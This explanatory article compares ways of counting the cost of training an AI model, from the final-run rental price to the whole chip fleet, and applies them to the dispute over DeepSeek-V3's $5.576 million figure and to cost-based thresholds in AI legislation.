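# What counts in the cost of training an AI model: the DeepSeek-V3 dispute and cost-based regulation

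## What can be counted as the cost of a training run

The training cost of an AI model is the money its developer spends to produce it. There is no standard way to calculate it, and published figures for a single model can differ greatly. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the training cost of its DeepSeek-V3 model at $5.576 million, and critics answered with figures up to several hundred times larger. Most of the gap comes from what each side counted. Legislators face the same ambiguity, because several AI bills and laws have tied a developer's duties to a sum of money.

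### How developers make a model

A large language model is a program that produces text and computer code. It learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. Workers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the developer then feeds the model an immense quantity of text and other material so that it learns general patterns. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training refines the model, partly through further training on selected examples and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training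 and testing until the model meets their specifications.

A developer tries many things before the final training run, which is the run that produces the released model and includes post-training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model writes), and the training of whole models that are never released.

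*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended a narrower measure that counts only pre-training, in part because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much computing. That reason has weakened because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

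### GPU-hours and FLOP

Most training runs use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics that perform many calculations in parallel. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so 1,000 GPUs running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. Chip-hour is the term used when the chip may be of another type, such as the TPUs that Google designs for itself. Rental prices use the same unit. For example, the index in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks the price of renting three models of Nvidia GPU in dollars per GPU-hour.

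A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a training run takes, while FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip can perform each second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, and a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

No real run keeps its chips at their rated speed for a week, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assume that developers achieve between 15% and 35% of the peak. They convert a model's training compute into money like this:

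Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The terms before the price are a way to estimate GPU-hours when the developer has not disclosed them.

### Renting and owning

Developers can rent their chips or buy them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but only part of that capacity goes to their leading AI laboratories.

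Renting usually needs little money at the start and gets a project going quickly, but it costs more over prolonged use. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who want to run published AI models, gives this advice for small projects, and the same reasoning applies to large ones. For the largest companies, access to finance also matters. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, says OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centers but could not secure financing on competitive terms. Such companies' contracts with providers generally cover reserved GPU capacity, network bandwidth and storage (Axios, *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*, 2026), but not the buildings.

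A company that rents chips gets a bill for the hours it used, but one that owns them paid for them months or years earlier, for many purposes, and has to decide how much of that cost to assign to any one model.

### Which activities, and at what price

An estimate of training cost depends on two separate choices: which activities to include and how to price an hour of computing. The estimate can cover the final run alone, or also the experiments, failed runs, data work and staff. It can price computing at the market rent or as a share of what the owner paid for the hardware. Disputes over training cost often confuse the two choices, so that a disagreement about whether to count experiments looks like a disagreement about the price of chips.

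The *final-run rental cost* is the number of GPU-hours in the final training run multiplied by a market price for renting a GPU for an hour. Anyone who knows the hours can calculate it. For a developer that owns its chips, the figure is hypothetical because it didn't pay that rent. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) expected public rental prices to overstate what the largest developers spend, because they mostly own their hardware or have private agreements. Their estimates based on rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on the value of the hardware.

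The rental figure also depends on the date. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in the rental price of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. According to Akash Network, a seller of computing capacity, SemiAnalysis' underlying numbers for a one-year contract were $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026.

The *amortized cluster cost* is the value that the hardware loses during the run, based on its purchase price, plus energy if the estimate explicitly includes it. The simplest method, straight-line amortization, spreads the purchase price evenly over the chips' expected life. Cottier and colleagues instead reduce the chips' value at the rate that newer chips improve, so a run early in a chip's life is assigned a larger share of the price.

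An owner's costs include power and maintenance as well as depreciation of the hardware. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) reproduces a formula by Zhuang and colleagues that adds the three together. The formula also includes the utilisation rate, because the price of a chip that is idle half the time is spread over half as many working hours.

The *full development cost* covers the final run, experiments, failed runs, data work and staff for one model. Its computing hours can be valued at either price. This cost is hard to delimit because research inside a company rarely serves only one model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, accept that some ambiguity in assigning such research to a model is inevitable.

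The choice of which activities to count can reverse the ranking of two models. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. It based the second conclusion on indirect evidence, the growth of OpenAI's research computing budget from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion or so in 2025.

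People also cite two larger sums in these arguments, though neither is the cost of a run. The *acquisition cost* is the up-front price of the chips, servers and networking that a run uses. Because the hardware outlasts the run, this sum is a poor measure of what training the model consumed, but Cottier and colleagues consider it the right measure of how much capital a newcomer would have to risk.

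The *fleet cost* is what a company spends to buy and operate all its AI chips, whatever it uses them for. Much of that use may be unrelated to training. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing for research and development and about half for inference (running finished models for users).

### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory buys 1,000 chips at $40,000 each, including each chip's share of the servers and networking. The acquisition cost is $40 million. The laboratory expects the chips to last four years, so under straight-line amortization they lose $10 million of value a year.

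The final training run uses all 1,000 chips for 36.5 days, a tenth of a year, so its amortized cost is $1 million. The run takes 876,000 GPU-hours (1,000 × 36.5 × 24), which cost about $1.75 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

The experiments, including failed runs, use three times as many GPU-hours as the final run. The experiments and final run together use about 3.5 million GPU-hours, which would cost $7 million to rent. Staff cost another $5 million, and the example assumes no separate cost for data. Full development therefore costs about $12 million at the rental price, or $9 million at the owner's price of roughly $1.14 per GPU-hour.

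| What the laboratory counts | At the rental price ($2 per GPU-hour) | By straight-line amortization (about $1.14) |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $1.75 million | $1 million |
| Final run and experiments | $7 million | $4 million |
| Final run, experiments and staff | $12 million | $9 million |

All six figures describe the same model. Using the rental price instead of the owner's price raises the cost of the final run by three quarters. Counting full development instead of only the final run multiplies the rental figure by almost seven, so in this case the activities counted affect the figure far more than the price used.

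The invented laboratory's proportions are plausible. Its total development compute is four times that of the final run, at the top of the range of 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues used. The company-wide spending that Denain and Wu examined suggests even higher multiples. The laboratory's acquisition cost is forty times the amortized cost of the run, within the range of ten to a hundred times that Cottier and colleagues found for real models.

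Small changes in the assumptions change the results substantially. If the chips were H100s, the same final run would cost $1.49 million at the October 2025 contract price and $2.06 million at the March 2026 price. If the chips sat idle half the time over their four years, each working hour would have to recover about $2.28 of the purchase price, and owning would cost more than renting even before electricity. If the laboratory owned 4,000 more such chips to serve its customers, its whole fleet would have cost $200 million to buy, but the figures in the table would stay the same.

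### Why a law might name a sum of money

A legislature that wants to regulate the most powerful AI models has to specify which developers the law covers. Legislatures usually do this with a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds it under closer scrutiny. AI laws have mostly used training compute as the quantity, but California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, included a threshold of $100 million in training cost.

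The money spent on a model is a rough proxy for both the model's capability and its developer's ability to bear regulatory duties. Models that take more computing to train tend to be more capable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that can spend that much on a model can presumably afford to test it and file reports. Heim and Koessler make a similar argument for compute thresholds, which they favour partly because compute tracks cost, so the thresholds spare small developers.

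Using cost as a measure also has practical advantages. A developer budgets for a training run before it starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer buying services from an outside provider may not know how much computing went into them, but it knows the price it paid, and an auditor can check that price.

Cost and compute are only loose proxies for each other, however. A developer could stay under a cost limit by replacing expensive human-written data with machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. It could stay under a compute limit by doing the reverse, since human-written data takes no compute. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend separate triggers for cost and for compute. Differences in efficiency weaken the link further. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed and utilisation,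 the hypothetical laboratory's $1.75 million could buy between about 4.7 × 10^23 and 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

A cost threshold in a statute also means little unless the statute defines which costs count. With a $5 million threshold, the statute's duties would apply to the invented laboratory if the definition covered full development, but not if it covered only the final run.

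## DeepSeek-V3: the final run at a rental price

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure is an estimate of what the final training run would cost at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation, with enough detail about the model and the cluster for outsiders to check the number of GPU-hours. The $2 rate is harder to check because DeepSeek used its own cluster and had no rental bill to show.

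### How DeepSeek reached the figure

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its 671 billion parameters are in small sub-networks called experts, and a routing mechanism picks a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word). As a result, the model uses only about 37 billion parameters per token. The amount of arithmetic in training depends on this smaller number, so the design explains much of the low cost.

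DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips to satisfy US export rules. Training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on this cluster. Pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took 2,664,000 GPU-hours. Context extension, further training that lets the model handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, took another 119,000 GPU-hours. Post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours.

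| Stage | GPU-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 (DeepSeek's assumption) | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $3,996,000 | $5,328,000 | $7,992,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $178,500 | $238,000 | $357,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $7,500 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $4,182,000 | $5,576,000 | $8,364,000 |

Pre-training makes up 96% of the total. The three stages together amount to 57 days of work for the whole cluster, of which post-training takes less than two and a half hours. DeepSeek also reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model during training, so the total includes no discarded and repeated work.

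Directly after the total, DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to measure what that part contributes. The technical report describes several such experiments. DeepSeek tested its method of training with 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format, which takes less memory and computes faster than the usual 16-bit formats) by training models at two smaller scales on about a trillion tokens. It also ran ablations on how V3 balances work between experts. The table leaves out the hours spent on these experiments and on training the R1-series model that DeepSeek used as a teacher in post-training. It also has no line for staff or data collection.

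Developers also have some freedom to decide where the final run begins and ends. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, cites V3's $5.576 million as an example of the usual method and gives the elapsed time of training instead. The model's developers ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings. In the first stage, they tried four learning rates (the size of the adjustments made to the parameters), using 256 GPUs for 36 hours on each. The total, about 36,900 GPU-hours, is more than seven times what DeepSeek recorded for all of V3's post-training. A developer that counted only the best of the four attempts would record about 9,200 GPU-hours. DeepSeek described its own total as covering only the "official training", and the very small post-training entry suggests that it drew the boundary narrowly.

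### Are the GPU-hours plausible?

In January 2025, many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated its costs. Epoch AI tested the claim by working out how much arithmetic the pre-training run needed and comparing it with what the chips could do in the reported time. The first step uses a standard approximation:

Training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model makes its prediction using one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. Multiplying these 6 FLOP by V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

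The second step is to find the most computation the chips could have done. Epoch assumed a peak speed of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP8, so 2,664,000 GPU-hours could deliver about 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing the result of the first step by this figure gives a utilisation of about 23%.

If DeepSeek had hidden most of its hours, the reported hours would imply an unrealistically high utilisation. Chips running constantly at peak speed would have finished pre-training in about 608,000 GPU-hours, which no real cluster could manage. At 35% utilisation, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for pre-training, the run would have taken about 1.7 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported nearly a million more. If the true number were ten times the reported one, the chips would have run at little more than 2% of their peak, which is hard to reconcile with the work on efficiency that the company's engineers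 describe.

The exact percentage depends on which peak speed is right. Epoch's figure is for H800s in the PCIe form, which plug into an ordinary server slot. DeepSeek describes servers in which NVLink and NVSwitch, Nvidia's fast connections, join eight chips, and such servers normally use the faster SXM form. An SXM chip peaks at nearly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP8, which would put utilisation at about 17%. In Denain and Wu's cost formula, Epoch AI uses the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which gives 35% for the V3 run. None of these results is a reason to think the hours are too low.

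Epoch concluded that the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design, and attributed this to the traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over groups of 64 GPUs, so the data for most tokens had to travel to other chips and back at every layer with experts. For each token, the cluster had to send a list of 7,168 numbers, at two bytes each, to eight experts in each of 58 layers, which comes to about 10^20 bytes over 14.8 trillion tokens. Sending all of it over the network between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, would have taken more than 11 days. That covers only the outward trip while the model makes its predictions. With the return trip and the backward calculation added, Epoch found that the transfers alone could easily take longer than the roughly 55 days of pre-training.

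DeepSeek avoided most of this delay by running transfers and arithmetic at the same time. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because the links inside a server are about three times as fast as the network between servers. Even so, the chips ran below their rated speed most of the time.

Epoch's test still relies on two figures from DeepSeek, the size of the model and the number of training tokens. Anyone can check the size because DeepSeek published the weights, and Epoch confirmed from the configuration file that the experts contain about 653 billion parameters. The token count can't be checked this way, but Epoch considered 14.8 trillion normal for a model of this scale. A much larger dataset would also have been difficult to process in the reported time, since twice as many tokens would have required a utilisation of 46%.

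In a second calculation, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general training-cost formulas to V3 and predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.5 million GPU-hours and a cost of $2.9 million. The predicted hours are within about 10% of DeepSeek's total, but the predicted cost is about half of DeepSeek's figure. Almost all of that difference comes from the price, which works out at about $1.16 per GPU-hour in the prediction.

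### Why other models took more hours

The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released in July 2024, drew the most attention. Meta reported using 30.84 million GPU-hours, about eleven times V3's total, to train it on a similar quantity of text. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, that would cost almost $62 million.

Meta's model does not divide its parameters into experts, so it uses all 405 billion to process every token. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens therefore gives about eleven times as much arithmetic as for V3, which matches the difference in hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to develop their own models, gives figures that allow the same check for another open model, the Swiss Apertus-70B.

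| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Reported GPU-hours | FLOP per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.66 million | 1.23 × 10^18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 1.18 × 10^18 |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 6 million | 1.05 × 10^18 |

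DeepSeek's chips thus did about as much useful arithmetic per hour as everyone else's. That is slightly disappointing, because FP8 should in theory run twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic that Meta used. The traffic between experts probably offset much of the gain.

V3 performed unusually well for the amount of compute used to train it. Epoch noted that Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model, had taken about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch attributed the difference to improvements in model design that Meta had not used, some of which DeepSeek had developed itself. One of these, a method for compressing what the model keeps in memory about earlier text, reportedly took months to develop, according to *DeepSeek*, an article by the German technology news site heise. The final run was therefore so cheap partly because of research whose cost DeepSeek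 left out of the $5.576 million.

### Is $2 an hour a fair price?

DeepSeek gave no source for its rental price and presented it as an assumption. H100 prices are a rough guide, since the H800 does the same arithmetic but has slower connections. *Olmo 3* also used $2 an hour for H100s in 2025. SemiAnalysis recorded one-year H100 contract prices of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, which would put V3's cost at $4.7 million and $6.6 million.

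All of these prices date from after V3's training, and none is for the H800. By late 2024, US rules had stopped Nvidia from selling the H800 to China. Scarcity could have made the existing chips more expensive to rent there than an H100 elsewhere, while their slower chip-to-chip connections would have made them worth less. The $2 seems to be a reasonable round number. DeepSeek used the same price a year later in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) to estimate the cost of running its models for users on H800s, which suggests that it is the company's standard assumption rather than a quoted market price.

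DeepSeek owned its chips, so its own cost for the run differs from the rental price. If the average gap that Cottier and colleagues found between rental-price and amortized estimates holds for V3, the run's amortized cost was closer to $3 million. But that depends on what DeepSeek paid for the chips and how much it used them between runs.

An error in the rental price could not explain the dispute. Doubling the price of an H800 from $1.50 to $3 an hour raises the cost of the run from $4.2 million to $8.4 million. According to heise, SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of the servers for DeepSeek's whole fleet at $1.6 billion. For the run to cost that much, an H800 would have to rent for about $574 an hour.

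### How the estimate became a headline

DeepSeek's presentation made the qualifications easy to miss. The report's abstract states that V3 needed only 2.788 million GPU-hours "for its full training", but the report doesn't explain which work this excludes until the introduction. The introduction also repeatedly describes the training costs as economical.

The first readers nevertheless roughly understood the figure. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, a blog post from the day after the weights appeared, the software developer Simon Willison called the training cost by far the most interesting detail and described it as an estimate. Willison also concluded that a model at the 2024 frontier could now be trained for less than $6 million. That is true of the final run, but it could easily mislead someone wondering what it would take to start from nothing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted,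 compared models by the GPU-hours used to train them. Karpathy wrote that this level of capability was supposed to need clusters of around 16,000 GPUs and that V3, if it held up in further testing, would be impressive engineering under tight constraints.

The figure reached a much larger public after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. R1 performed about as well on benchmarks as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. Many people took the $5.6 million for the cost of R1. The mistake was understandable, because DeepSeek had built R1 from V3's base model and kept the same architecture. But V3's table did not include the reinforcement learning that turned the base model into R1, and DeepSeek had not published a cost for it. Epoch AI, which estimated that cost at about $1 million, observed that the public discussion often confused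 the two phases of training.

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer of its chips if a leading model cost so little to train. The V3 figure was weak evidence for this fear because it left out the chips developers need to run experiments and serve users. More than a year later, Fortune (2026) still repeated the simplified account, saying that V3 and R1 had shaken markets by showing that an open model could reach the frontier on a "relatively tiny budget".

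The apparent cost gap between DeepSeek and American developers depended on which of the American companies' costs people used for comparison. SemiAnalysis pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model by the US company Anthropic that performed about as well as V3, had cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic had raised billions because it also had to pay for experiments, data and staff. If the training figure is right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost between 2 and 18 times as much to train as V3's final run. Comparing that run with Anthropic's fundraising instead would give a factor of hundreds or thousands.

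People then became too suspicious of DeepSeek's figures. Epoch found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported anything, and V3's GPU hours are consistent with those of other models, which supports Epoch's view.

V3's cost figure also stood out because few developers publish one. The table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists $5.576 million for V3 in a column labeled simply as cost in US dollars. For Apertus-70B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, it lists GPU-hours but leaves the cost blank.

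### What DeepSeek reported for later models

DeepSeek has since disclosed less about its training costs. According to The Decoder, every model it released between V3 and V4 reused V3's design. The last of them, V3.2, came out in December 2025. Its report does not open with a table of hours and dollars, as V3's did. DeepSeek wrote in the introduction that the post-training budget exceeded 10% of the pre-training cost. For V3, the share was about 0.2%.

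That percentage is hard to convert into dollars because DeepSeek started V3.2 from a saved version of an earlier model, V3.1-Terminus. It continued that model's pre-training on about 946 billion tokens. At V3's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, this would take about 170,000 GPU-hours, or $340,000 at $2 an hour. If "pre-training" in DeepSeek's sentence means the original V3 run, post-training took more than 266,000 GPU-hours and cost at least $530,000. A final-run rental cost for V3.2 could then be around $1 million, or more than $6 million if it included the inherited pre-training.

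*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives no GPU-hours or cost in its abstract, introduction or pre-training section, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives neither in its abstract or introduction. Both report active parameters and training tokens, so the method Epoch used on V3 can give a rough estimate of GPU-hours and cost. The table below assumes that DeepSeek's chips did as much arithmetic per hour as in V3's pre-training and keeps the rental price at $2 per GPU-hour.

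| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Pre-training cost by V3's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.3 million (reported) |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | about $4 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | about $16 million |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | about $7 million |

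These are estimates of scale only. V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text, and the table assumes that training used the larger number. The figures also omit post-training, which had become a much larger part of the work. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for the final model.

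It is uncertain which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors from the Chinese company Huawei. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, an analysis by a newsletter on Chinese technology, concluded that V4 had probably depended on Nvidia chips for training and that DeepSeek had adapted it to run on Huawei's afterwards. ChinaTalk's account is more detailed and draws on a close reading of the technical report. If V4 was trained on Ascend processors, a rental price for Nvidia's H800 can't be used to estimate its training cost.

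V4 was also harder to train than V3. DeepSeek described notable instability during the run, which it handled at first by going back to earlier saved versions of the model. ChinaTalk, citing the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, reported a serious training failure in mid-2025 and thought a failed run had probably delayed V4 by months. The method DeepSeek used to calculate V3's cost would exclude such a run, however many GPU-hours it used.

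## SemiAnalysis's estimate: the whole fleet of chips

On 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's shares fell, SemiAnalysis responded to DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million by estimating what the company's hardware had cost. It believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H800. It estimated the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Together, these come to $2.54 billion, about 456 times DeepSeek's figure.

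SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion estimate covers the whole fleet of GPUs. DeepSeek began inside High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI in its trading. High-Flyer spun it off in May 2023, financed it and continued to share staff and computing with it. The two companies used the GPUs for trading, inference and research as well as training. SemiAnalysis stated all this and did not claim that V3 cost $1.6 billion to train.

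### What the estimate rests on

heise published the count by type of chip. It comes to 60,000, because it adds 10,000 A100s from the generation before Hopper. The last column below converts each type into H100s by its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic: 312 trillion FLOP/s for the A100, 989 trillion for the H100 and H800, and 148 trillion for the H20.

| Chip | Estimated number | How DeepSeek could have obtained it | Equivalent in H100s |
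|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | High-Flyer bought them in 2021, before the export rules | about 3,200 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Grey market, since US rules barred their sale to China | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal purchase until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Legal purchase at the time of the estimate | about 4,500 |
| Total | 60,000 | | about 28,000 |

Some of these numbers are much firmer than others. The A100 figure is among the firmer ones, because High-Flyer had no reason to hide a legal purchase in 2021. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s for V3, so the estimate of 10,000 assumes that it had almost five times as many. For the H20s, SemiAnalysis wrote of "orders for many more" and noted that Nvidia had made over a million chips for China in nine months. That shows many were available, but not how many DeepSeek had received by the time it trained V3.

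The H100s are the most doubtful chips in SemiAnalysis's count. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. He also mentioned Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek's advances fully complied with the export rules. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but if SemiAnalysis's count is right, the statement is wrong, at least about the fleet as a whole.

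SemiAnalysis modelled the dollar amounts from this count and referred readers to its own Accelerator Model for more detail. It was firmest about a much lower figure, saying it was "confident" that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. As further signs of a large fleet, it cited job advertisements in which DeepSeek boasted of unlimited access to tens of thousands of GPUs. But recruiters have reason to exaggerate, and the number could include High-Flyer's chips.

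Others repeated the 50,000 figure that month, which made it look better supported than it was. According to heise, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, possibly because of a misunderstanding of "Hopper". Amodei had made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in the essay, where he credits SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips.

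In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert cited a range of 20,000 to 50,000 GPUs. The low figure came from ChinaTalk and the high one from Dylan Patel, the lead author of SemiAnalysis's post. Lambert gave both in A100 equivalents. By rated speed, 50,000 A100s are worth only about 16,000 H100s, so his high figure described a much smaller fleet than 50,000 H100s.

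### One line in a bill of materials

SemiAnalysis compared the $6 million to the cost of one part on a product's bill of materials, which people had mistaken for the price of the whole product. V3 also needed new ideas about model design, tests of those ideas and a team to carry them out. The main example was DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses the memory a model uses for earlier text by about 93% per query. Developing it occupied a whole team and used GPU-hours.

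The argument is sound for research costs, although the example also shows how hard it is to assign them to a particular model. DeepSeek had already used the method in V2, released in May 2024. Assigning the full cost of developing it to V3 would leave none of that cost in V2's total.

SemiAnalysis also listed the cost of owning the hardware as missing, but this part of its objection is weaker. DeepSeek priced its GPU-hours at a market rent of $2 each. A company that rents out GPUs has to recover what it paid for the servers, the electricity and the building, so a normal rent already includes a share of those costs. DeepSeek's figure therefore includes the hardware cost for the hours it covers, though it omits the hours DeepSeek spent on other work.

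The fleet estimate doesn't supply the missing costs either. DeepSeek's GPUs are much more like a factory than one of its products, so their price isn't the cost of a single model. High-Flyer bought the A100s two years before DeepSeek was a separate company. DeepSeek also used its servers to develop V2 and R1, so charging the full $1.6 billion to each of V2, V3 and R1 would count the same servers three times.

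### Putting both figures on the same basis

DeepSeek's figure covers one run of about 57 days. SemiAnalysis's covers a fleet that High-Flyer and DeepSeek bought over several years and could expect to use for several more. The two become comparable if the fleet's cost is divided by the GPU-hours it can supply:

Cost per GPU-hour = fleet cost ÷ (GPUs × years × 8,760 × share of time in use)

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The number of years is an assumption, because SemiAnalysis did not say what period the $944 million covers. Four years is a reasonable life for such chips, and it fits SemiAnalysis's other work. Its *AI Cloud TCO Model* describes how the firm calculates the hourly cost of owning a GPU server from the purchase price, power, data-center space and the cost of capital. By 2026, SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* put that cost, for one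 of the largest cloud companies, at $1.17 an hour for an H100 and $1.22 for an H200, a later Hopper chip.

If the $944 million covered only one year, operating each of the 60,000 chips would cost about $1.80 an hour, excluding the servers. That is far above the 2026 figures for hardware and operation together. Over four years, the full $2.54 billion comes to $1.21 per chip per hour, which is close to those figures. The match is partly luck, since the fleet mixes cheap and expensive chips, but a period of about four years is much more plausible than one.

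The next table applies the resulting prices to V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours. The first row divides the money among the 50,000 Hopper chips alone, as most press reports implied, and the second row divides it among the Hopper chips and the A100s.

| GPUs sharing the $2.54 billion | Cost per GPU-hour at full use | V3's final run at full use | V3's final run at half use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $1.45 | $4.0 million | $8.1 million |
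| 60,000 | $1.21 | $3.4 million | $6.7 million |

DeepSeek's $5.576 million lies inside this range. Its assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour equals the cost of ownership if the GPUs were in use about 60% of the time with a fleet of 60,000 chips, or 73% with 50,000. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much the GPUs were actually used, but neither figure would be strange for a fleet shared by a research laboratory and a trading firm.

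The figures are so far apart because V3's final run used a tiny part of the fleet's available hours. It occupied 2,048 of the 50,000 GPUs, about 4%, for 57 days out of four years, also about 4%. Together that is 0.16% of the available hours, and 0.16% of $2.54 billion is about $4 million.

SemiAnalysis's total works out at about $26,700 of server cost per GPU, but this average could understate what DeepSeek paid for its H800s, which are worth more than A100s or H20s. If an H800 with its share of the server had cost twice as much, an hour at full use would cost $1.97 and the run about $5.5 million. The 2,048 chips would have cost about $109 million to buy, compared with $55 million at the average price.

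So every number in SemiAnalysis's estimate can be right even if V3's final run cost roughly what DeepSeek reported. The other 99.8% of the fleet's hours went to experiments, other models, serving users, trading and idle time, and neither figure shows how much of that time was spent on V3.

### Lambert's and Amodei's figures

Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, tried to estimate V3's share. Laboratories usually test an idea in thousands of small runs, on models of perhaps 1 to 7 billion parameters, before attempting a large one. Lambert's own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to work out how to post-train its Tülu 3 model, and only one of them would count as the final run. For V3, Lambert thought the pre-training experiments had probably taken two to four times the compute that DeepSeek reported.

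At $2 per GPU-hour, those experiments would have cost between $11 million and $22 million, bringing the total with the final run to between $17 million and $28 million. That total excludes the cost of staff and of the R1-series model that generated some of V3's training data. The multiple is based on an experienced practitioner's judgment, not DeepSeek's records, but this is the only one of these estimates specific to V3's development.

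Lambert's better-known estimate is that running the whole company for a year cost DeepSeek closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million. Lambert assumed that the GPUs had probably cost over $1 billion, at $30,000 per H100, and that computing cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Electricity and the salaries of a team with 139 technical authors would each add more than $10 million. These items don't add up exactly to $500 million, and Lambert admitted to knowing little about business costs in China.

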